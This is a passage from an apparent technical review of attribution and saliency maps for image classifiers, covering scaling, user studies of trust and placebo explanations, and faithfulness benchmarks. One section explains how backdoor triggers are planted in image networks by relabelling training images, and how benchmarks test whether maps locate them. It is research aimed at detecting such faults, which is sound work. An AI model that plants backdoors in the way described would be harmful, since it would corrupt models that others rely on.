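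The two positions on Grad-CAM can be reconciled. Yang and colleagues selected a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels, and multiplying a whole map by $p(1-p)$ doesn't change its ranking. Faint maps therefore don't lower Grad-CAM's score in their test, but removing features that support other classes raises it. With the same settings, a viewer may see a blank map. The result for Integrated Gradients is harder to explain. One possible explanation is that the probability changes along only a short part of the line from the baseline, so the map depends heavily on a few points.

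Yang and colleagues also report that the choice of output mattered less on datasets with more classes. They attribute this to softmax spreading probability over more classes, but a network with 1,000 classes can still assign 99.9 per cent of the probability to one of them. Their three datasets also differ in image size and content, so the number of classes may not be the cause.

### Changes in output in robustness tests

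A robustness test checks whether similar images get similar maps, usually by making small changes to an image and measuring how much its map changes. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that these tests largely ignore changes in the model's output. A faithful map should change when the prediction does. In one of the paper's examples, adding random noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel led the network to misclassify about half of the copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85 per cent, although the images still looked similar.

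Some tests compare only images with the same predicted class, but the model's confidence can still differ between those images and change the map. If noise lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.55, the factor $p(1-p)$ rises from 0.0099 to 0.25. The gradient of the probability then becomes 25 times as large, even if the logits respond to every pixel as before. A test that measures the distance between the raw maps would rate the method as unstable, although the map correctly shows this change.

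Kiourti and colleagues propose a test that limits how far the output may move. An altered image $\tilde{x}$ counts as similar to $x$ if it meets two conditions:

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta, \qquad \|\tilde{x} - x\|_2 \le \rho$$

Here $F_y$ is the logit of the predicted class, $\delta$ limits the change in that logit, and $\rho$ limits the change in the image. An image generator trained separately for each photograph produces varied copies that the network still puts in the same class. The score is the average distance between the original map and the maps of these copies.

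Kiourti and colleagues applied their test to networks for handwritten digits, small photographs and chest X-rays, each in a well-trained version and a briefly trained one. Their score ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both versions. On the small photographs, an older measure ranked Integrated Gradients last for the well-trained network but fourth for the briefly trained one. They take the stable ranking as a sign that their score measures the attribution method and not the quality of the network.

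The objection to earlier tests is sound, but the new test only partly addresses it. In the image examples, $\delta$ is 5. If the predicted class's logit in a two-class network is 5 higher than the other, its probability is 99.3 per cent. Lowering that logit by 5 reduces the probability to 50 per cent, yet the two images would still count as similar. The test also doesn't limit changes in the other logits, so even a small $\delta$ wouldn't keep the confidence constant.

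The stable ranking could have another cause. The formula measures the distance between maps in their own units, so a method with small values will tend to look robust, and halving a network's logits would halve the distances between its logit-gradient maps. To compare methods fairly, one could first divide each map by its root mean square, so that the average squared attribution is 1 in every map. Binder and colleagues do this when measuring distances between maps in randomisation tests. But it also removes real differences in strength between the original image's map and those of its copies, so the results would concern only the pattern.

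### Choosing a scale and an output

The right scale depends on whether the viewer wants to compare the strength of attributions or only their location, and the choice of output depends on what the viewer wants explained.

| Comparison | Output | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly one network's predictions for different images are supported | Probability, with a complete method such as Integrated Gradients | Shared, set by a high percentile of the whole set |
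| Where different methods place the evidence in one image | The same output for every method | Per map, by the same rule |
| Why the network preferred one class to another | Difference between the two logits | Subtract the raw maps, then normalise once |
| Which regions two networks rely on | Difference between the same two logits in each network | Per map |
| Where the evidence lies when confidence is close to 100 per cent | Difference between logits, or probability with Integrated Gradients | Per map |

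Per-map normalisation is reasonable for comparing methods because their raw values have no common unit. *Does Explainability Transfer?*, a benchmark from August 2026, compares methods this way. It takes absolute values and rescales every map to run from 0 to 1, so that its measures reflect where the relevance lies and not how large the numbers are. Readers can tell from such maps whether two methods highlight the same region, but not whether one found stronger evidence.

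When a set mixes confident and weak predictions, one scale is rarely enough. A figure can show each map twice, once on the shared scale and once normalised by its own extremes, with the probability and total attribution printed beside it. In the two-dog example, the shared scale would show that one prediction has ten times as much attribution as the other, and the separate scales would show that both predictions rely mostly on the face.

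## What viewers conclude from attribution maps

In a side-by-side comparison, people decide which map looks best. Their choice is good evidence about attribution methods only if the maps they prefer also help them understand the model. User studies can test this, but they measure several different things:

- Preference: which map a person chooses or rates highest.
- Trust: how far a person is willing to rely on the model or the map.
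- Confidence: how sure a person is of their own answer.
- Performance: how well a person predicts the model's output or spots its errors.

The classifier that relied on snow might come with a neat map of the dog. A viewer who likes the map may trust the classifier and feel sure that it will recognise the next husky on snow, a mistake that only a performance test would reveal.

Researchers still often measure preference and trust. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision viewed gradient maps from three differently trained networks, without knowing which network had produced which map. They rated how much they trusted each classification and whether the map gave enough information to understand it, then picked the easiest to understand of three maps shown side by side. None of these questions had a right answer, so high ratings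 can't show that the students understood the networks.

### Ratings, performance and mathematical scores

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, measured trust, satisfaction and performance for a set of maps and scored the same maps mathematically. They analysed data from 166 graduates in information or communication technology, about half of whom had no experience with saliency maps. Each participant saw maps from only one of three methods (Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME).

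The participants worked through 12 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. For each class, they saw three photographs with their maps, estimated what percentage of that class's images ResNet-50 classified correctly, and judged which of six further photographs it would get right. They gave their ratings at the end.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
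| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Trust in the classifier (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |

The groups did not differ significantly in trust or satisfaction. But the Grad-CAM group's accuracy estimates were 2.2 points closer than the Guided Backpropagation group's (95 per cent confidence interval 0.2 to 4.2) and 3.2 points closer than the LIME group's (1.3 to 5.1). For single photographs, only Grad-CAM's advantage over LIME was significant. Kares and colleagues give standardised effect sizes only for Guided Backpropagation against LIME, where both performance differences were 0.2 standard deviations and not significant.

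Before collecting data, Kares and colleagues predicted that Guided Backpropagation would do best in both ratings and performance, because they expected people to prefer edges to surfaces. Neither prediction held. The ratings alone gave no reason to choose Grad-CAM.

Grad-CAM's advantage was small and may not be due entirely to the method. Participants saw Grad-CAM maps laid over a clearly visible photograph, LIME maps over a faint one and Guided Backpropagation maps on no photograph at all, although the original always appeared directly above. Zhao and colleagues found that rendering alone can change viewers' judgements. The study also had no group without maps, so it can't show whether any of the three methods helped. Because each person rated only one method, a preference that would emerge in a side-by-side comparison might not appear in the ratings. In an earlier study that Kares and colleagues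 cite, participants who ranked the methods against each other preferred Grad-CAM to LIME.

A different method did better on the mathematical scores. Insertion restores pixels and deletion removes them, as in Murphy and Shrestha's pixel tests, and monotonicity measures whether the class probability rises in line with the attributions as pixels are restored. Sparseness and entropy measure how concentrated a map is, and average sensitivity tests robustness. The last column shows whether participants' accuracy estimates were significantly better or worse for classes whose maps had better scores.

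| Score | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME | Estimates when the score was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 | Worse with LIME |
| Deletion (lower) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 | Better with Guided Backpropagation and LIME |
| Monotonicity (higher) | 0.734 | 0.830 | 0.486 | Worse with Guided Backpropagation |
| Sparseness (lower) | 0.428 | 0.808 | 0.556 | Worse with Guided Backpropagation and LIME |
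| Entropy (lower) | 10.49 | 9.30 | 10.11 | Better with Guided Backpropagation, worse with Grad-CAM |
| Average sensitivity (lower) | 0.910 | 1.673 | 0.901 | Worse with Grad-CAM and LIME |
| Share inside the object's box (higher) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 | Better with Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation |

Guided Backpropagation had the best value on four of the seven scores. But in 7 of the 12 significant associations, better scores went with less accurate estimates. With Guided Backpropagation, a rise of 0.1 in monotonicity went with estimates 3.2 points further from the truth. A rise of 0.1 in the share of the map inside the object's box went with estimates 1.8 points closer.

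These associations are weaker evidence than they look. Each score has only 12 values per method, one for each class, and the statistical models accounted for differences between participants but not between classes. If the accuracy for one class happened to be easy to guess, the scores of that class's maps would appear to help.

Guided Backpropagation's maps are the most concentrated by entropy but the least concentrated by sparseness, which is odd because the two measure nearly the same thing. One possible explanation is that higher sparseness values actually mean sparser maps, as they do for the commonly used Gini index. If so, the two scores agree and two of the seven counterintuitive associations disappear.

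Kares and colleagues suggest that Guided Backpropagation may suit regulatory audits, where faithfulness matters most, though they call the evidence inconclusive. The randomisation experiments count against this suggestion, because the method's maps barely depend on the class being explained.

### Changing only the correctness of the explanation

Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation maps differ in appearance as well as faithfulness, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of faithfulness. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the appearance constant and varied only how correct the explanation was.

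Participants saw artificial curves instead of photographs, so they couldn't rely on recognising an object. Each curve had 200 points, and a stretch of 30 points contained either a peak or a valley, which determined whether a simulated AI put the curve in class A or class B. Random ups and downs of similar size surrounded this stretch. A heatmap marked the part of the curve behind the decision, but participants still had to work out what to look for there.

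Baer and colleagues made explanations less correct by shifting the highlighted region sideways until it covered 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the relevant stretch of the curve. The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, each saw one level of correctness. They practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision for 20 more without feedback.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Correct predictions | Participants who named the right pattern |
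|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. Reducing correctness from 100 to 70 per cent lowered performance by 14.6 points (95 per cent confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2), or 0.76 standard deviations. Reducing it further to 55 per cent made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive (interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7).

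Participants were split in a way the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80 per cent of the decisions, while many others scored close to chance. With 70 or 55 per cent correctness, nobody predicted more than 75 per cent.

Participants' own ratings were a poor guide to how well they understood the AI. When the heatmaps were 70 per cent correct, 40 per cent of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and when the heatmaps were 55 per cent correct, 37 per cent agreed, although predictions in both cases were little better than guesses. With fully correct heatmaps, 59 per cent agreed. The ratings correlated weakly to moderately with performance when the heatmaps were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), but the correlations were mostly near zero otherwise.

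The experiment gives good evidence that correctness can matter, but it doesn't show how correct a map of a photograph needs to be. The rule was simple, the AI was never wrong, and every group saw some heatmap. Poor performance at 70 per cent could mean that the heatmap gave participants too little information or that it drew their attention to the wrong place.

### Why a map on the object convinces people

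People looking at photographs usually know what the object is before they see the map, so they accept a map that highlights the object because it fits their expectation. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that agrees with what one already believes. These viewers are judging the map's plausibility rather than its faithfulness to the network. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that they may call an attribution method correct even though the network uses other features.

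Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned this idea into a formula. They propose that people start by expecting the AI to classify an image as they would, and then compare its map with the one they would draw themselves. The viewer's belief that the AI chose class $c$, after seeing map $e$ for image $x$, is

$$P(c \mid e, x) \propto P(c \mid x) \, \exp\big(-\lambda (1 - s_c)\big)$$

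Here $P(c \mid x)$ is the viewer's belief before seeing the map, $s_c$ is the similarity between the map and the one the viewer would draw to justify class $c$, and $\lambda$ sets how much a mismatch counts.

Suppose a photograph shows a toaster and a quill, and a viewer gives "toaster" a probability of 0.7 and "quill" 0.3. The map's similarity to the viewer's drawing is 0.2 for "toaster" and 0.8 for "quill". With $\lambda = 3$, multiplying the two probabilities by 0.09 and 0.55 and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the probability of "quill" to 0.72. The viewer now favors "quill" because the map highlighted a region they did not expect for "toaster".

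The result is different for the husky and the wolf. A viewer would outline the same animal to justify either class, so a map of the animal matches both drawings equally well, and the viewer goes on believing that the classifier predicted "husky". An attribution method that always highlighted the object would not correct this belief even when the classifier had output "wolf".

Yang, Folke and Shafto tested the theory with 89 images, 59 of which ResNet-50 had misclassified. In each trial, participants chose which of two classes the network had picked. A separate group drew the regions they thought mattered. Participants without maps chose the true class 73 per cent of the time, as though the network usually agreed with them.

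Maps improved people's predictions by about 14 percentage points on the misclassified images and slightly worsened them on the others. They made predictions worse on 33 of the 89 images. The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's answers. Some of that agreement arises because the formula starts from the answers of the group without maps, but including the comparison with people's drawings significantly improved the fit.

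Viewers who compare a map with their expectations can notice an error when the map highlights a surprising region, but they can also miss one when the map looks normal.

Evidence from text supports the same mechanism. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), participants rated highlights made by people above those from Integrated Gradients, but only when the AI's answer was correct. The paper suggests that viewers rate an explanation higher when it marks the words they would have marked themselves.

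*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) surveyed how papers interpret saliency maps of agents trained to play video games, and found that expectations strongly shaped researchers' readings too. In one interpretation, an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. It is hard to think of an experiment that could disprove such a claim.

### Trust and confidence when the prediction is wrong

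*HIVE* (2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation, including Grad-CAM, with nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations increased trust even in incorrect predictions, and they weren't distinct enough for people to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps and describes several in which maps made people agree with the AI more often without making them more accurate. Well-placed maps could be a disadvantage because they led people to agree whether or not the AI was right. In a study by Cau and colleagues, maps raised agreement with predictions the AI was unsure of and lowered agreement with confident ones, the opposite of what one would want.

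Attribution maps can mislead experts too. Sayres and colleagues found that maps helped physicians only when a disease was present, and led some of them to diagnose the disease in normal images.

Maps don't always make people more confident or more trusting. Participants in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) predicted a network's output and rated their confidence in each prediction. Their confidence was similar with and without maps, typically "slightly confident". Their accuracy varied much more with the kind of image. It was 79 per cent when the network had correctly recognised the class, 47 per cent when it had wrongly reported the class and 37 per cent when it had missed it. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), adding saliency maps to explanations based on named concepts did not significantly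 change how often people agreed with the model.

### Placebo explanations

A placebo explanation looks like a real one but contains no information about the prediction. If people do equally well with either, the benefit doesn't come from learning about the model.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave 320 lay participants a photograph, ResNet-34's predicted label and its confidence score, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants also saw a heatmap or three similar training images. As a control, one kind of heatmap came from a separate network that finds the most eye-catching object in a picture without using any information about the classifier's decision.

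The table shows the percentage of correct answers for ImageNet photographs and for a harder task with 120 breeds of dog. The classifier was wrong on two thirds of the images, half of which had been altered to fool it.

| Shown with the label and confidence score | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9 | 56.7 |
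| Object map unrelated to the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly. On the dog images, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation than with no explanation or with the placebo. Extremal Perturbation searches for the pixels that best preserve the class score.

Nguyen and colleagues also reweighted the results to match how often easy, hard, correct and incorrect cases occur among unaltered ImageNet photographs. The classifier alone, with a cut-off on its confidence score, correctly accepted or rejected labels 80.8 per cent of the time. People shown the score reached 84.8 per cent, and people shown a heatmap reached up to 88.8 per cent. Placebo maps also beat the classifier by roughly 6 points or more, so some of the improvement with heatmaps may have come simply from directing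 people's attention to the object.

Colin and colleagues got a different result in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022). According to Müller, people predicted the AI's output less well with placebo maps of this kind than with no map, while real maps could help. The results may differ because Nguyen and colleagues' participants could often check a label by recognising the object themselves, whereas Colin and colleagues' participants had to predict what the AI would do, and a map unrelated to the AI could only mislead them.

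The most recent placebo experiment, *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), tested written explanations. Participants used a model's features, performance figures and SHAP values to judge how large its error was. Some also read a language model's description of the prediction, and others read a description of a different prediction. Accuracy was 45.0 per cent without a description, 47.9 per cent with the right one and 45.8 per cent with the wrong one, and none of the differences was significant.

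Average confidence was 3.81 without a description, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. The rise was clear for the right descriptions, but for the wrong ones it fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). This suggests, but does not establish, that an irrelevant explanation can make people surer of their answers, and it is only indirect evidence about maps.

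*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study of 60 people in which meaningless explanations made it harder for participants to judge how well an AI system performed.

### Tasks where maps help

Human judgement is still needed, because explanations are made for people, and a perfectly faithful map is of little use if nobody can learn from it. Automatic scores may not measure how useful a map is to people. Nguyen and colleagues found that three common measures of how well a map fits the object correlated poorly with how well people and the classifier performed together.

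Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 47 compared showing people saliency maps with showing them no explanation. Of those 47, 55 per cent found benefits, 30 per cent found harms and 70 per cent found no effect. The figures add up to more than 100 per cent because one study could report all three in different conditions, and Müller warns against concluding much from them.

The task matters more than these totals. Müller found that maps helped most consistently when people were looking for a bias or a bug in the model. In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, people who saw maps were less willing to recommend a biased model for sale, though they did not reject it completely, and more willing to recommend a normal one. The maps helped when the model relied on a spurious correlation, such as the snow behind the husky, but not when its training labels were wrong or some of its weights had been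 reset.

Participants had to predict the AI's output in all three of Colin and colleagues' experiments, but attribution maps helped in only two. The maps helped people detect a bias and learn how the AI told two similar kinds of leaf apart. They didn't help people predict when it would confuse two similar species of fox. Müller suggests that the maps looked almost identical for correct and incorrect predictions. One would expect this if the AI used the same parts of both animals, because a map shows where the evidence is but not how the AI interprets it.

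Maps were also consistently useful for teaching. People who saw them as feedback while learning to distinguish similar categories did better on a later test. Professional developers told interviewers that maps helped them form and check hypotheses about a model's faults, but confirmation bias affected this work too. Some developers stopped looking for further bugs once they saw an apparent problem in a few examples.

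Explanations that include saliency maps can help people predict a network's mistakes but make them worse at predicting its correct classifications. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), Yang, Vong and colleagues asked two groups to predict ResNet-50's classifications. One group saw saliency maps together with example images, and the other saw no explanation. The group with explanations predicted 44.0 per cent of the network's mistakes, compared with 32.5 per cent for the other group, but 78.9 per cent of its correct classifications, compared with 85.3 per cent.

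Overall performance rose from 49.8 to 55.0 per cent, partly because the experiment contained twice as many mistakes as correct classifications. If the same rates held for a classifier that was right on 80 per cent of images, overall performance would fall from 74.7 to 71.9 per cent. The explanations would improve overall performance only if the classifier was wrong on more than about 36 per cent of images. Someone auditing a model for faults might still accept lower overall performance, because a missed error can do more harm than a false alarm.

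## Testing maps with planted features and by removing pixels

Viewers can like a map that isn't faithful to the model, so researchers also test maps against the model itself. They can build a model for which they already know part of the right map, or change the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how the output changes. Neither approach depends on a viewer's taste, but each relies on its own assumptions.

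### Planting an artefact and scrambling the labels

Suppose a cancer centre stamps the time in the corner of its X-ray images, and a general hospital doesn't. The centre's images show cancer more often, so a network trained on both sets may learn to predict cancer from the stamp. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* to ask whether attribution maps would reveal the fault.

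Adding a stamp to every cancer image doesn't establish which map is correct, because the network could use the tumour instead. Zhou and colleagues found this weakness in an earlier benchmark, where the background perfectly predicted whether a photograph showed a dog or a bird. A network trained on those photographs could reach high accuracy from either the background or the animal alone. A map that highlighted the animal might therefore have been faithful, although the benchmark counted it as wrong.

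Their remedy is to make the original content useless:

1. Keep each image's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise.
2. Alter the images whose new label is positive, for example by adding a watermark.
3. Train a new network on the result and measure its accuracy on test images.

With $r = 0.5$, the new labels are unrelated to what the photographs show. A network that ignores the watermark can only guess, and its chance of getting 95 per cent of 200 test images right is far below one in a trillion, so high accuracy shows that the network uses the watermark.

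The score is the share of a map's total attribution, ignoring signs, that falls in the altered region $F$:

$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the attribution to pixel $i$. In an image without a watermark, $F$ is the place where it would have been, because the network can use the watermark's absence as evidence for the negative class.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species. Each network's photographs had one of five alterations: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue. Seventy of the networks were more than 95 per cent accurate, and for these the score should have been close to 100 per cent. None of the five methods tested (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently scored that high.

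SHAP did best, with 69 per cent of its attribution in a region that covered 40 per cent of the image on average. A random map would have put 40 per cent there. SHAP gave a pixel inside the region about three times as much attribution as one outside it, but almost a third of its attribution still fell on pixels that were useless for the task.

The methods also had trouble in the cases where people most need them. They often found a watermark more easily when it was present than when its absence was the evidence. SHAP found more visible watermarks better, but an auditor could probably spot those without a map. Attribution to the altered region should have risen as a network became more accurate during training, and so relied more on the alteration, but it rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks.

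Raising $r$ above 0.5 makes the original content partly useful again, so the correct share is no longer 100 per cent. Zhou and colleagues used Shapley values to set a lower limit. Suppose $r = 0.8$ and the network is perfectly accurate. Accuracy is 0.5 with no information, at most 0.8 with the bird alone, and 1 with the watermark, whether or not the bird is visible. Averaged over both orders, the watermark adds at least

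$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 0.8)\big] = 0.35$$

out of a total gain of 0.5, or 70 per cent. SHAP followed this pattern for watermarks but not for the other alterations, even though it is meant to approximate Shapley values.

The same procedure works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. The network was over 97 per cent accurate, so it must have been using the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6 per cent of its total attention weight, which people sometimes read as attribution. Articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words, so the weights were barely better than chance.

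### Grids in which some attributions are impossible

Scrambling the labels lets us infer which region a network uses from its accuracy. Rao and colleagues avoid that inference with DiFull, which modifies the network so that parts of the image can't affect the output. They take the two-by-two grids of photographs described earlier, pass each photograph through the convolutional layers separately, and give each its own classification head, the part of the network that turns features into class scores. The score for the top left photograph then doesn't depend on the other three cells, so any attribution to those cells is an error.

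The bottom right cell shows another photograph of the same class as the top left. A method that only detects features of that class will highlight both photographs.

Grad-CAM did that because it weights each feature map by its average gradient. Suppose a feature map has an activation of 4 in both cells, with a gradient of 0.5 in the connected cell and 0 in the disconnected one. The average gradient is 0.25, so both cells get 0.25 × 4 = 1. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient would have given 2 and 0. Layer-CAM, a variant that skips the averaging, didn't make this error.

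All the backpropagation methods, by contrast, were nearly perfect, because no gradient flows back into a disconnected cell. But on ordinary grids, where all four photographs can affect the score, plain gradient maps look like noise, and their positive values fall outside the target cell almost as often as inside it. A viewer would probably prefer Grad-CAM's tidy blobs, even though Grad-CAM made definite errors on DiFull and the plain gradient maps did not.

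A high DiFull score is still only weak evidence that a method is good. Guided Backpropagation also scored nearly perfectly, although the randomisation tests showed that its maps depend little on the class being explained. Its signal can't reach the other cells either, so it can redraw the photograph in the top left cell without lowering its score. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't show whether attributions inside the target cell are correct, because the right answer there is unknown.

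Because the wiring is also artificial, Rao and colleagues tried a version called DiPart, which keeps the separate heads but lets a little information pass between cells. The results were very similar.

### Backdoor triggers

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden rule that makes a network predict a chosen class whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the image. Experimenters plant one by adding the trigger to some training images and changing their labels to the chosen class. They can then check that the network uses the trigger by comparing its predictions for the same photograph with and without it.

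Yang and colleagues built their benchmark, BackX, on this comparison. The trigger changed the prediction in up to 100 per cent of test images. To score a map, they replace its highest-ranked pixels with the corresponding pixels from the clean photograph. If those pixels cover the trigger, the network's prediction should change from the chosen class back to the original one. They also measure trigger recall, the share of the trigger that the highest-ranked pixels cover.

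Restoring the clean pixels has an advantage over measuring overlap alone. A network may need only part of a trigger, and a faithful map would then highlight only that part. The map's recall would be low, but restoring those few pixels would still disable the backdoor.

The benchmark covered nine methods on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs. Methods based on gradients or integrated gradients generally did better than Grad-CAM and the related FullGrad when the trigger was visible. Gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10, while integrated-gradient methods did best on the traffic signs. Every method was better at lowering the score of the chosen class than at restoring the score of the original class.

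Two of the findings support judgements that Smilkov and colleagues had made by eye. SmoothGrad was among the best methods at locating the trigger, and gradient maps did better with absolute values than with signed ones. In a third finding, Guided Grad-CAM did much better than Grad-CAM, although it fails the weight randomisation test that Grad-CAM passes. The results differ because finding a small pattern requires fine detail, which Guided Grad-CAM adds, while the weight test checks whether the map depends on the layers that determine the class.

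More visible triggers were not easier for the methods to find, so a method that misses a faint artefact may also miss an obvious one. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because a network learns an obvious trigger with little adjustment of its weights.

### Sixteen methods against a blank map

Casper and colleagues used trojans for a harsher comparison in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). They applied 16 attribution methods from Captum, a widely used software library, to images containing a trigger. The target map was 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else. They scored each method by the average absolute difference between this target and the method's map, which had values from −1 to 1.

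The comparison included two baselines, an edge detector and a blank map of zeros, which use no information about the network. Most methods beat the edge detector most of the time, but all except occlusion lost to the blank map almost every time.

The first result is mildly reassuring after the comparisons with edge detectors in the randomisation experiments. The second looks devastating, but it owes much to the scoring rule. Take an image of 100 pixels with a trigger that covers 4 of them:

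| Map | Values on the 4 trigger pixels | Values on the other 96 | Total difference from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Trigger on a faint background | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.05 | 4.8 |
| One trigger pixel | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

The map with the faint background scores worse than the blank one, although its trigger is twenty times as strong as anything around it and a viewer would see it at once. So a method can score worse than a blank map and still be useful to a person. However, a blank map is easy to beat, because marking a single correct pixel and nothing else is enough. Fifteen of the methods rarely beat it, which means that the attribution they scattered over the rest of the image usually outweighed whatever they placed on the trigger.

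Occlusion probably has an advantage because it scores each patch by how much covering it changes the output. If the network's prediction depends almost entirely on the trigger, covering any other patch barely changes the output, so the background stays close to zero. Yang and colleagues left occlusion out of BackX, citing the heavy computation and unreliability of methods that alter the input, so their results can't confirm its lead.

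### Synthetic birds with removable parts

Watermarks and triggers can establish that the model uses a region, but not how much each part of an ordinary object should count. FunnyBirds, a dataset by Hesse and colleagues, makes this measurable with computer-generated birds built from six parts: beak, eye, feet, tail, wings and body. Experimenters can remove the wings and show the true background behind them, which is impossible with a photograph. The training set includes birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings is similar to images the network was trained on.

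The right attribution to a part $S_j$ is then the measured effect of removing it:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } S_j)$$

With this benchmark, the experimenters don't have to assume that the model uses a part, because they measure the part's effect on the model's output. They can even test a poor model, since its mistakes have measurable causes too.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the approach in 2026 to black-and-white silhouettes of the birds, to curves traced from the birds' outlines, and to tables of numbers. They compared each map with the measured effects in several ways. "Similarity" adds up the overlap between the two and is 1 for a perfect match. "Separation" measures how well the map distinguishes the relevant places from random ones, and 0.5 is what a random map would get. These are the results for silhouettes:

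| Method | Similarity | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 |
| Plain gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 |

LIME ranks first on separation and last on similarity. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that the superpixels used by LIME and KernelSHAP cleanly separate the bird from its background, but that both methods fail to assign importance to the right parts of the bird. A viewer who checks whether the highlights fall on the object would approve of such a map but learn little from it about the beak or the wings.

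None of the similarity scores was good, and they varied widely between images. For Integrated Gradients, the standard deviation was 0.430, larger than the average.

On the tables of numbers, the plain gradient had a similarity of 0.980 to the right answer, against 0.642 for Integrated Gradients. But the experimenters had defined the right answer as the effect of lowering one feature by one step, a hundredth of its range, which is almost the definition of a gradient. In the earlier model $y = 3a - 2b$, the effects of such steps are proportional to the gradient, (3, −2), and not to the Integrated Gradients result, (3, −4). The high score confirms that gradients measure the effects of small changes, but the comparison doesn't show that Integrated Gradients is bad at measuring what it is designed to measure.

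Removing one part at a time also brings back the problem of the two dogs. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a bird, the "right" attribution to each is zero.

### Deletion and insertion

All these tests require a special model or dataset. Deletion and insertion work on any classifier and any photograph, which helps explain why researchers use them so widely. Deletion works as follows:

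1. Rank the pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the first pixel with a fill value, such as black, and record the model's output. Leave it replaced, replace the next one, and continue to the end of the ranking.
3. Plot the output against the number of replaced pixels and measure the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means the output fell sharply as soon as the top-ranked pixels were removed. Insertion instead starts with an image made entirely of fill and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

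Both scores rest on the assumption that replacing a pixel only removes its information. But a black patch is itself a feature the network can respond to. Zhou and colleagues also object that when either of two features is enough for the prediction, the one replaced first looks useless.

### Why the fill colour matters

A model with two pixels can show how the fill value can decide which map scores better. Let the output be $y = 3a + 2b$, with brightness values of $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.8$, so that $y = 1.8 + 1.6 = 3.4$. One map ranks $a$ first and another ranks $b$ first. For two pixels, the area is the sum of the outputs after each replacement.

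| Fill | Pixel replaced first | Output after one replacement | Output after both | Sum (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | $a$ | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Black (0) | $b$ | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Grey (0.5) | $a$ | 3.1 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| Grey (0.5) | $b$ | 2.8 | 2.5 | 5.3 |

With the model and both maps unchanged, the map that ranks $a$ first scores better than the other with black fill but worse with grey fill. This is because $a$ is already close to grey, so replacing it with grey changes little.

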